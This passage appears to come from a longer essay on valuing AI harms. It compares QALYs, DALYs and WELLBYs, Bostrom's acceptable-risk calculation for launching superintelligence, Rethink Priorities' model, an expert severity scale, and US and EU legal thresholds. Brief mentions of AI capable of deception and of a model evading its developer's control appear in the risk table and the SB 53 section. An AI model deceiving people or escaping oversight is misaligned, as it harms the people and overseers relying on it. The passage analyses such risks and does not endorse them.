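The main alternative is for the government to insure what private companies can't. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a version of the American system for nuclear accidents, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. In return, the government could demand security measures and charge premiums. Unlike Weil's damages, premiums don't depend on a near miss, but somebody still has to estimate the risk to set them. A government also couldn't pay out after an extinction, so for the worst outcomes a premium can only discourage risky projects or fund prevention. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes returning the fees to the industry to fund research that reduces the risk.

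## Counting harm in years of healthy life

The value of a statistical life is the same whether a disaster kills a child or a 90-year-old, and it does not cover harms that kill nobody. Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) address both problems by counting years of life and weighting each year for health. In principle, a loan refusal that leads to depression and a pandemic that kills a million people can then be measured in the same unit, and nobody's income affects the result.

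### Where health weights come from

Most QALY weights come from surveys that ask how many years of life people would give up, or what risk of death they would accept, for full health. In a time trade-off, an interviewer describes a condition and asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with it. Someone who says seven gives the condition a weight of 0.7. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living with the condition for certain and a treatment that would either restore full health or kill her immediately. If the highest risk of death she would accept is 20%, the weight is 0.8.

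Researchers can't ask about every condition, so they use questionnaires that describe health in general terms. The best known, EQ-5D, covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Members of the public value a sample of the possible combinations of answers, and researchers estimate the rest with a statistical model. In the first British set of values, based on interviews with about 3,000 people in the 1990s, the worst combination scored −0.594, which means people thought it considerably worse than being dead.

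The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) counts losses instead of gains. Researchers working with the World Bank and the World Health Organization developed it in the early 1990s to compare the burden of different diseases:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with the condition × disability weight)

A DALY weight is 0 for full health and 1 for a state as bad as death. If a man develops a condition with a weight of 0.2 at age 40 and dies at 70, 16 years short of the analyst's standard lifespan, he loses 16 + (30 × 0.2), or 22 DALYs. The weights now come mainly from surveys in which respondents read descriptions of two people and say which is healthier. A QALY weight reflects what people would give up to avoid a condition, so it may include the condition's effects on their work and families, while a DALY weight is meant to cover health alone. Averting one DALY is therefore only roughly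 equivalent to gaining one QALY.

Life-satisfaction measures ask people to rate their own lives, usually from 0 to 10. The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on wellbeing defines a WELLBY as one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year, and values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices. Respondents don't have to imagine an unfamiliar illness, and their ratings can reflect unemployment, loneliness or unfair treatment. Death is harder to include, because an analyst has to decide which rating is as bad as being dead. If being dead is rated 0, a year of life at a rating of 7 is worth 7 WELLBYs, but if it is rated 2, the same year is worth 5.

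The choice of measure can nearly double the value placed on a small harm. Suppose a refused loan applicant becomes depressed for a year. Her health weight falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and her life satisfaction falls from 7 to 5. At the British health department's £70,000 per QALY, the harm is valued at £14,000. At £13,000 per WELLBY, it is valued at £26,000.

### What the change of unit does to the price of a catastrophe

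When they valued each American life at $7 million, Shulman and Thornley found that their $400 billion package of protective measures was worth $646 billion. In a footnote they repeat the calculation in years of life. A catastrophe that killed every American would cost about 14.58 billion years of life, or 44 per person. With the same cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points, the same 5/9 chance of dying and the same 7% discount rate, they get

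0.001 × 5/9 × 14.58 billion × $100,000 ÷ 1.07^10 = $412 billion

The package is still worth more than it costs, but by 3% instead of 62%. The only real change is the value placed on a year of life, which falls from about $157,000 ($7 million per life spread over the years lost) to $100,000. At $50,000 per QALY, a threshold that American researchers often cite, the benefits would be only $206 billion. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis, and that nobody has updated it for inflation or higher incomes since it became popular in the mid-1990s. With their best estimate of the cut in risk, 0.5 percentage points, the benefits would be about $1 trillion even at $50,000 per QALY.

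Counting years also gives more weight to the deaths of younger people. The death of a 20-year-old with 60 years left counts six times as much as that of a 75-year-old with 10 years left. This has little effect on the total for a catastrophe that kills people of all ages alike, but it matters more when we compare a harm that falls mainly on the old with one that falls mainly on the young.

### Bostrom's calculation of an acceptable risk

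Shulman and Thornley ask how much it is worth paying to reduce a risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) uses years of healthy life to ask how large a risk is worth taking to launch superintelligence, meaning AI with abilities far beyond human ones. He compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people who are already alive.

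People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would develop medicine that holds everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be roughly 1 ÷ 0.0007, or 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

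which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. The general rule, which also allows for the quality of life, is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) ÷ (q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates without superintelligence and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality weights for life in each case. In the example, m0 is 1/40, m1 is 1/1,400 and the quality weights are equal.

The 97% depends on the enormous gain in lifespan. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. If those years were also twice as good, it would be 66.7%. But on the usual health scale, full health is 1 and the average is around 0.85, so better health could make each year at most 1.18 times as good, which would put the threshold at 43%. Bostrom's higher ratios must include benefits other than health, such as material abundance.

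### Waiting, discounting and risk aversion

Launching now or never are not the only options, since safety research might lower the risk while people wait. In Bostrom's basic timing model, it is best to launch when the risk has fallen to

(m0 − m1) ÷ (m0 + r)

where r is the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. Each year of waiting means that about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit, so waiting is worthwhile only while the gain in safety is larger than that loss. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the best moment to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%. Starting from a 50% risk, this takes 9.4 years.

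The next table adds three assumptions one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. The delays come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the risks follow from its formulas. The last two columns assume a 50% initial risk that falls by 10% a year.

| Assumption added | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% yearly discount rate | 44% | 11.3 years | 15% |
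| Life afterwards is twice as good | 72% | 6.7 years | 25% |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting makes the largest difference to the now-or-never threshold. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 32.6 years today, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2. At 1.5%, the British rate for health effects, the threshold is 61%. Someone who expects superintelligence to add only 20 years and discounts at 3% should accept a risk of no more than 15%.

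Concave utility, the assumption in the last row, means that each extra year adds less value than the one before. Bostrom raises the total of discounted, quality-adjusted years to the power 0.74, a typical figure from studies of how people value length of life. This implies only weak aversion to risk. He notes that few people would accept an even chance of doubling their remaining lifespan or dying at once, but someone with this exponent would take the gamble if the chance of dying were below 40%, which seems far too much risk to accept. Under stronger risk aversion, such as the elasticity of 1.3 that the UK government uses for income, immediate death would be infinitely bad and no risk of it would be acceptable.

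A social welfare function that gives extra weight to the worse off has the opposite effect and favours an earlier launch, because the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose from a launch and less time to wait for a safer one. At a 3% discount rate with no change in quality, someone with 5 years left gains from a launch if the risk is below 87%, but someone with 60 years left gains only if it is below 34%. Since everyone faces the same launch, an earlier one would expose younger people to a risk that is against their interests.

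The direction of the effect depends on who counts as worse off. If a person who reaches 70 has already had a full life, the young have the stronger claim, and the best launch date is much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable after 70 mostly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

In many of Bostrom's scenarios, it is best to develop an AI system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". His reason is that he expects safety research to progress fastest once developers have a finished system to test. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military projects.

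### Objections to the calculation

In another footnote, Bostrom says that x can also stand for the expected fraction of humanity that a launch kills. The formula therefore gives the same result for a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone as for one that is certain to kill 97% of people, about 8 billion, and give the survivors 1,400 years each. In both cases the average is 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years per person. That is two years more than without superintelligence, so a planner who only maximised expected years of life would approve both.

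Most people would regard the second launch as mass murder for the benefit of the survivors. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations has a reason to think the first is worse, because it will probably leave nobody to have descendants. Adding safety research to the model doesn't remove the problem, because the best launch in the first row of the table still has a 19% risk, which the formula treats as equivalent to killing 19% of humanity for certain.

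Bostrom has replied that the 97% figure only shows when life expectancy would rise, and that it would be misleading to call such a risk acceptable. He also says that deliberately killing part of the population may differ from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that such killing would produce very unequal outcomes. These are good reasons to reject the second launch, but they don't come from counting years of life, so a planner who accepts them is weighing something else as well.

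His broader defence is that the interests of existing people are only one component of a wider moral view, and that it is useful to study each component separately. He leaves the interests of future generations for later work and says that his analysis does not by itself support any policy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström anticipates this defence and rejects it. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones, especially when policymakers may take the results literally. The calculation could be sound even if this criticism of Bostrom's priorities is right. But Häggström also criticises the calculation itself for measuring well-being while mostly ignoring preferences. Bostrom discusses concern for relatives and friends, and argues that old people's concern for the young roughly cancels out young people's concern for the old. Häggström replies that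 he cares about people who are not yet born, and that the model can't include this preference. He expects that most people would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life.

That prediction could be tested, because the question is a standard gamble, the method health economists use to set QALY weights. They ask people what risk of death they would accept for better health, whereas Bostrom calculates the acceptable risk from assumptions about lifespan and quality of life. If the public's answers were much lower than his thresholds, the thresholds would lose the support of that method, though a defender could still argue that people had misunderstood their own interests.

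Häggström also points out that Bostrom says nothing about consent. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and proposes that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. The surgery analogy also leaves out consent. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if the operation would raise her life expectancy.

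The model also leaves out outcomes worse than death, although the health scale allows for them. Suppose a launch had a 1% chance of leaving everyone alive for 1,400 years in a state with a weight of −0.5, such as inescapable servitude. Each person would lose 0.01 × 1,400 × 0.5, or 7 QALYs in expectation, more than a sixth of the 40 years they have now. The long lifespans that make a successful launch so valuable would also greatly increase the harm from this kind of failure.

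### Measuring discrimination by its effects on health

The harm from algorithmic discrimination is easiest to measure in healthy years when the algorithm makes decisions about health care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a system that American hospitals used to select patients for extra help with complex conditions. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost and treated this as a measure of need. Hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so the system underestimated how ill Black patients were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of the patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. To convert the harm to QALYs, an analyst would also have to know how many QALYs the extra help adds per patient, then multiply this by the number of patients who wrongly missed it.

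The link between a biased lender and health is less direct. Yin Paradies and colleagues (2015) combined 293 studies and found that experiences of racism had a correlation of 0.23 with poor mental health and 0.09 with poor physical health. Most of the studies surveyed people only once, so poor health could make people more likely to notice or report racism, or something else could cause both. The studies also measured exposure to racism in general, while the regulator needs to know the effect of one refused loan.

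If better studies supplied that effect, the calculation would be simple. Say 5% of the 2,000 people who miss out on loans become depressed for six months, and their health weight falls by 0.2 during that time. The loss is

2,000 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 QALYs a year

At £70,000 per year of healthy life, the loss is worth £700,000, or £350 for each of the 2,000 people. The lowest award for injury to feelings in a British court would give each of them £1,200. All the inputs are invented, but the example shows why a health measure is likely to produce a low figure. It assigns no loss to the 95% who stay well, however badly the bank has treated them.

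A DALY would miss even more, because its weights are meant to exclude the social consequences of a condition. Life satisfaction ratings would reflect some of the anger and humiliation of people who don't become ill. But people often adapt to unfair treatment, so the ratings may recover while the treatment continues. Like other welfare measures, they miss any wrong that the victim never discovers.

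### The charge that QALYs discriminate

Critics also accuse the QALY of discriminating against disabled people. Suppose one treatment would give ten more years of life to a woman whose disability means each year is weighted at 0.6, and another would give ten years to a woman in full health. The first woman gains 6 QALYs and the second gains 10. At £30,000 per QALY, a health service would pay up to £180,000 to extend the first life and £300,000 to extend the second. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because someone already unlucky enough to be disabled then gets lower priority for life-saving treatment.

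The simplest remedy would be to give life with a disability a weight of 1, but then preventing or curing the disability would count as no gain, and a health service would have no reason to pay for it. This dilemma arises whenever a single weight is used to measure both the benefit of a cure and the value of survival.

The weights may also be wrong. They usually come from the general public, and people who live with a condition tend to rate their lives higher than outsiders expect. Bostrom cites a similar finding that more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health, which implies a weight of at least 0.92. The people who made decisions for them underestimated this reluctance.

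This matters for catastrophic risk as well as medicine. In Bostrom's formula, someone with a lower present quality of life has less to lose. If superintelligence would raise life expectancy to 60 years and bring everyone to full health, a person with a weight of 1 should accept a risk of up to 33%, but a person with a weight of 0.5 should accept up to 67%. If the 0.5 comes from the public's mistaken idea of her life, the formula will overstate the risk she should accept.

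American law restricts the use of QALYs for these reasons. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatments under Medicaid, the public insurance programme for low-income people, partly because the plan relied on public judgements about life with disabilities. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the programme for older and disabled people, from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide what it covers. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 applies a similar principle to drug-price negotiations. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a rule against denying or limiting care on the basis of measures that place a lower value on extending disabled people's lives. These restrictions cover only health care, so they don't stop a regulator from comparing AI risks in QALYs. However, a regulator who used QALYs to compare discrimination with other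 harms would be relying on a unit that Congress considers discriminatory in medicine.

Some alternatives value added years equally. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American non-profit that assesses drug prices, reports a measure called equal value of life years gained. It gives every added year the same weight, about 0.85, which is the average for the general population. Both women in the example would gain 8.5. But the measure ignores any improvement in quality during the added years, so a treatment that adds ten years at a weight of 0.5 scores the same as one that adds ten years at 0.8. Anirban Basu and colleagues proposed another measure in 2020, health years in total, which counts every added year in full and then adds any improvement in quality over the entire longer life.

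Equal weights are easy to apply to a catastrophe that threatens everyone. Shulman and Thornley in effect use them, because they price each year at the QALY rate without adjusting for health. If each year had a weight of 0.85 instead, the $412 billion would fall to about $350 billion, less than the package costs. An analyst who uses equal weights therefore still has to decide how much each year is worth, and in this case that choice determines whether the package's benefits exceed its cost.

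### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a model that puts existential risk and ordinary health programmes on one scale. The first version, released in 2023, expressed results as DALYs averted per $1,000. For health charities, it used existing estimates with a margin for uncertainty. For work on existential risk, it ran 150,000 simulations of the future and compared the years of human life with and without the work. In most runs the work made no difference, but in a few it saved humanity, and in others it caused human extinction. When users allowed for a very long future, the average switched between positive and negative from one set of runs to the next, and became stable only after billions of simulations.

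In May 2026 Rethink Priorities opened the *Cross-Cause Fund*, which uses a newer version of the model to divide donors' money among global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. The fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round.

For each charity or fund, the model starts with estimated effects in six periods, from the next few years to more than 500 years ahead. It then calculates

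score = Σ (weight of the effect) × (size of the effect in each period) × (weight of the period)

Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* gives a human year lived with disability a weight of 1. Relative to that, users weight other effects, such as years of life saved, years lived by people born later, and doublings of one person's income for a year. They can also choose how much to distrust extreme results.

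Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives an example with slightly different weights: 1 for a year of life, 0.8 for a year lived with disability and 0.3 for an income doubling. Effects more than 500 years away count a tenth as much as immediate ones. The table shows the scores of three funds, first by expected value and then with a heavy discount on the best 2.5% of each fund's possible results.

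| Fund | Expected value | Best results discounted |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |
| Biosecurity | 1.1 × 10^31 | −5.2 × 10^29 |
| AI risk | 1.1 × 10^30 | −2.7 × 10^31 |

On expected value, the AI fund's score is more than 10^25 times GiveWell's, because preventing extinction saves all the people who might live afterwards. Dividing the weight of the distant future by 10^18 would still leave the AI fund far ahead. But almost all of this value comes from a few simulations with extremely good outcomes. Discounting those simulations makes the fund's score negative, because the simulations in which its work backfires keep their full weight. Both columns use the same evidence about the funds, so the ranking depends almost entirely on how a donor treats extreme outcomes.

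Donors who are unsure can divide their confidence between the two approaches, but the result depends on how they combine them. Suppose a donor has 80% confidence in the sceptical approach and 20% in expected value. Dividing the money between the approaches in those proportions gives GiveWell $8 million out of $10 million. Averaging the scores gives the biosecurity fund everything, because its expected value is so large that it outweighs everything else even at 20% weight. Rethink Priorities reduces this problem in its own fund by using 14 sets of moral and empirical assumptions, some of which give no weight to the far future, and several methods of aggregating them.

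The model has no category for discrimination, although parts of the harm could enter through health or income. Suppose each of the 2,000 missing loans would have raised a £20,000 income by £2,000 for one year. If income is counted on a logarithmic scale, each raise is worth about 0.14 of a doubling. At the example's weight of 0.3 years of life per doubling, the 2,000 loans are worth about 82 years. But someone who thinks the bank has violated a right could not enter that objection directly. The model does include simplified versions of moral theories that are not based on outcomes, but Rethink Priorities describes them as proxies for what those theories would recommend, because the model has to give every option a single score.

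## Severity scales and legal thresholds

A severity scale can include discrimination without assigning it a monetary value. The scale has a few levels, from trivial to catastrophic, and each level has an entry for every kind of harm, such as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a degree of unequal treatment. An assessor finds the entry closest to the harm in question and assigns the harm to that level. This is quick, but two harms at the same level count as roughly equally bad, so the scale still implies exchange rates between them, whether or not its designers chose those rates deliberately.

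### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a five-level scale to compare 24 AI risks, including unfair discrimination and AI-assisted weapons. The ratings come from a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. The 272 experts came from 37 countries and answered in September, October and November 2025, with 214 completing all three rounds. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of ratings ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. One hundred experts reported expertise in unfair discrimination.

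For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how likely each level of harm was by 2030. Experts did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and again assuming that they take cost-effective precautions. The scale covers ten areas of harm, four of which the table shows in shortened form. The others are infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, democratic norms and privacy.

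| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias | None to limited restrictions |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Severe restrictions on thousands of people |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination | Widespread violations affecting thousands |
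| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Near-total suppression of rights for up to millions |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Abolition of rights across continents |

The researchers then calculated each risk's mean severity, which is the average of the level numbers weighted by their probabilities. In an example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart by the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that led the study, probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% for levels 1 to 5 give a mean severity of 2.55. These are the five highest-rated risks if companies and governments carry on as they are:

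| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| People using AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Unfair discrimination was not in the top five, so its mean severity was no higher than 3.44. With precautions, its chance of catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, because all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more and discrimination was not among the five that stayed above 10%. One expert commenting on discrimination put 70% on substantial harm and 30% on severe harm, because employers, lenders, hospitals and courts, in the expert's view, are adopting biased systems faster than safeguards. Those probabilities give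 a mean severity of 3.3, close to the top five, with no chance of catastrophe.

Only 0.05 separates the means of the top five, so the ranking is imprecise. The scale may also have missed some of what worries experts. When the researchers asked all the experts to name their three greatest concerns, relying too much on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. The results also don't show how much to spend on precautions. Precautions lowered the chance of catastrophe by up to about ten percentage points, but the researchers deliberately left them undefined, so nobody can work out what that reduction would cost.

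### The exchange rates inside the scale

The two entries that mark the start of a catastrophe imply a price for a death:

$100 billion ÷ 1 million deaths = $100,000 per death

This is less than a hundredth of the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses as the value of a statistical life. At that value, a disaster that killed 10,000 people would do $142 billion of harm, which is catastrophic by the money entry but only severe by the deaths entry.

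The implied price of a death also changes from level to level. Severe harm starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which implies $1 million per death, and ends at a million deaths or $10 billion, which implies $10,000 per death. The price falls because the level covers a ten-thousandfold range of deaths but only a hundredfold range of money.

None of these prices is anyone's considered view of what a life is worth. The researchers first set the threshold for a catastrophe at $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 per death. Experts who tested the survey thought $10 billion was too low because some AI-related harms already cost more than that in a year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but kept the number of deaths the same. As a result, a loss of $50 billion now falls in a gap between two levels. The researchers concede that the entries at each level may not be equivalent,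 and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong beside 100 million deaths instead of one million. They think agreeing on better entries would take a separate Delphi study.

The mismatch affects the results because experts may have had different entries in mind. A 10% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $10 billion, while a 10% chance of a million deaths, at $14.2 million each, is an expected loss of $1.42 trillion. The study reports both as a 10% chance of catastrophe. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most established risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable. That is plausible for a million deaths, but the expected financial loss is $2 billion a year worldwide, which is small compared with the cost of road accidents.

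Some experts apparently reached the catastrophic level by adding up many small losses. Two of them wrote as if the threshold were $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. One, discussing false information, pointed to the cost of scams. The other, discussing discrimination, doubted that ordinary precautions could keep losses from biased decisions below that amount. On this reading, it is a catastrophe if 200 million people each lose $100 a year. That total is serious, but it isn't what people who worry about engineered pandemics mean by a catastrophe. This difference in meaning helps explain why the experts' figures are so much higher than those from the 2022 forecasting tournament, which counted only disasters that killed more than a tenth of humanity. The Delphi researchers add that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it.

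Exchange rates for discrimination are harder to work out, because the entries for unequal treatment don't include the number of people affected. If 20 million people lived in apartheid-like conditions, the $10 billion at the top of the severe level would come to $500 per person, well below £1,200, the lowest British award for injury to feelings.

The scale also doesn't specify what an assessor should compare a harm with. One expert raised this issue about a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Certain versions overestimate it for some groups of patients, so these patients are less likely to get a transplant, and some die waiting. The more accurate alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover. The formula could be responsible for dozens or hundreds of deaths a year compared with a perfect test, but perhaps far fewer compared with the care these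 patients would otherwise receive.

### Averaging levels and taking the highest

Mean severity treats every step between levels as the same size, although the money entries rise about a hundredfold or more at each step. Suppose one risk is certain to do substantial harm, while another has an 80% chance of doing minor harm and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. The certain harm ranks higher, with a mean severity of 3.0 against 2.6. But if each harm is valued at the smallest sum for its level, the expected loss is $1 million for the first risk and $20 billion for the second.

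This method favours discrimination, which the expert quoted above considered certain to do at least substantial harm but incapable of causing a catastrophe. Using the smallest sums again, that expert's probabilities give an expected loss of about $31 million. The 12.8% chance of catastrophe from false information gives $12.8 billion, more than 400 times as much, even though the mean severities are 3.3 and 3.44. Mean severities are therefore unsuitable for comparing expected harms. Someone who thinks expected harm gives too much weight to remote disasters may still prefer them, but would need a reason for treating the steps between severity levels as equal.

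The method can also remove discrimination from the rating altogether, because MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that applied when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. If each of the bank's 2,000 missing loans costs an applicant £1,000, the loss is £2 million a year, which is rated substantial. The unequal treatment is probably minor on this scale, since "clear to systemic discrimination" is a level 2 entry. The bank's overall rating is therefore substantial, and it would be the same if the refusals had nothing to do with ethnicity. One advantage of taking the highest level is that a grave violation of rights keeps its rating even if nobody loses money. But this approach doesn't account for a financial loss and an insult together being worse than the loss alone.

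The scale's origins help explain these problems. The researchers adapted it from an AI harm framework that Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase wrote in 2023 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, and from severity scales that Simon Mylius published in 2024. Mylius also built a tracker that uses a language model to classify reports of AI incidents. A tracker can record each kind of harm separately, so a given level of discrimination doesn't have to be as bad as the same level of financial loss unless someone combines the levels into a single rating.

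### Thresholds in American laws and company policies

Laws on catastrophic AI risk also set thresholds in both deaths and dollars. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic under the law if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as an AI model helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

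New York's legislature passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Its thresholds were 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it that December after securing agreement to amendments modelled largely on California's law.

AI companies use larger numbers. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, gave almost the same figures as examples of a catastrophe.

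| Threshold | People | Money | Implied price per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study, catastrophic | 1 million killed | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Say 2,000 killed or gravely injured | Say $200 billion | $100 million |

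These prices need the same caution as those in the Delphi study. The laws and OpenAI's policy count a serious injury the same as a death, although US officials value most serious injuries at a fraction of a death. OpenAI's wording is also so broad that the implied price could be anywhere from about $10 million to $1 billion. Lawmakers also had no need to make a threshold's casualty count and dollar amount equivalent, because the threshold is meant to determine whether certain duties apply. For example, a risk of 51 deaths and a risk of 51 million deaths both meet California's threshold.

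The implied price does show which kind of disaster meets a threshold with less harm. At $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths are worth $710 million, so California's law covers deadly incidents at a slightly lower level of harm than destructive ones. OpenAI's standard would be met by 2,000 deaths, worth about $28 billion, or by $200 billion in damage, about seven times as much.

None of these thresholds lists discrimination as a harm. If a lending model wrongly refused loans to a million people, this would not count as a catastrophe under California's law, because a refused loan is neither a serious injury nor damage to property. OpenAI's "economic damage" could include the financial cost of the refusals, but not the insult to the people refused, and the threshold would be met only if the total reached hundreds of billions of dollars.

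Other laws usually cover discrimination. California's civil rights rules on automated hiring systems, in force since October 2025, set no minimum number of victims, so a single rejected applicant can bring a complaint. California therefore has a high threshold for catastrophic risk and none for discrimination. This difference lets each law use a test that suits the harm, and it is consistent with the view that one act of discrimination is already a wrong. But it doesn't help an official who has to divide one budget between the two kinds of harm.

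### Risks to fundamental rights in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. It applies this definition both to health and safety and to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, the right to a fair trial and freedom from discrimination.

The Act bans AI systems whose risks it treats as unacceptable, imposes requirements on high-risk systems and leaves most others alone. Its list of high-risk uses includes judging whether people are creditworthy, so the bank's lending model is high-risk by category, without any calculation. Its definition of a serious incident covers deaths, damage to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Unlike the American thresholds, this list includes discrimination, but it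 has no numbers, so it implies no exchange rate between a breach of equality law and a death.

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall's *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) examines whether a definition that seems to call for numbers can work for rights. They report that the European Commission said in its 2021 assessment of the proposed law that effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money. They find that the Commission has since published no method for calculating risk, even though the Act requires companies to assess it.

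Gasiola and colleagues think the Commission was partly right. Money suits the right to property, and courts have awarded sums for some other breaches, such as €400 for mishandled data in the *Bindl* case. But money does not suit freedom of expression or the rule of law, and some losses are hard to observe. A person whose data leaks may lose control over part of her life, or stop saying what she thinks, without any visible injury. They therefore suggest an ordinal scale, which ranks violations from less to more serious without stating how much worse one is than another. Courts already produce such rankings when they decide, for example, that protecting someone's personal data outweighs a company's freedom to do business in a particular case. With enough decisions, an analyst could infer how much importance judges give to different factors.

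### Why a ranking cannot simply be multiplied by a probability

An ordinal scale avoids the false precision of prices, but it doesn't combine easily with probabilities. For example, the order alone doesn't determine whether a 50% chance of a moderate violation is worse than a 10% chance of a serious one. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy, whose work on balancing rights Gasiola and colleagues cite, gives light, moderate and serious violations the values 1, 2 and 4. The next table compares his values with another set that keeps the same order.

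| Risk | With values of 1, 2 and 4 | With values of 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of a moderate violation | 0.5 × 2 = 1.0 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| 10% chance of a serious violation | 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 | 0.1 × 100 = 10 |

The moderate violation is the greater risk with Alexy's values, but the serious one is greater with the others. A ranking doesn't show which set of values is right. Anyone who multiplies these values has to decide how much worse a serious violation is than a moderate one, which is the judgement the ordinal scale was meant to avoid.

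Gasiola and colleagues reduce this problem by considering severity first. A regulator ranks systems by how badly they could interfere with rights, and estimates probabilities only for those above a chosen level of severity. The result can differ sharply from a ranking by expected harm. Suppose system A has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harm rated 1,000, and system B has a 50% chance of a harm rated 10. Their expected harms are 0.1 and 5. A regulator who investigates systems with an expected harm above 1 will look only at B, while one who investigates systems with a severity above 100 will look only at A.

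They argue that the Act already works this way. With some exceptions, it bans the police from using AI to identify people in public places in real time, however likely a particular use is to cause harm. The list of high-risk uses also starts from severity. A low probability of harm counts in a company's favour only afterwards, when the company argues that its listed system poses no significant risk in practice.

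This approach would put the AI-assisted pandemic near the top of the regulator's list whether its probability is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million, so it is useful for deciding what to investigate when forecasts are unreliable. But it is a poor guide to spending the £10 million, because the pandemic would rank just as high even if its true probability were 1 in a trillion.

Gasiola and colleagues interpret the Act as involving two balancing decisions, in which severity is only one factor. Lawmakers first weigh the harm to rights against the purpose of the system. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons. Lawmakers then weigh the reduction in risk from regulation against the burden on companies and regulators, and decide whether to ban the system, impose requirements or accept the risk.

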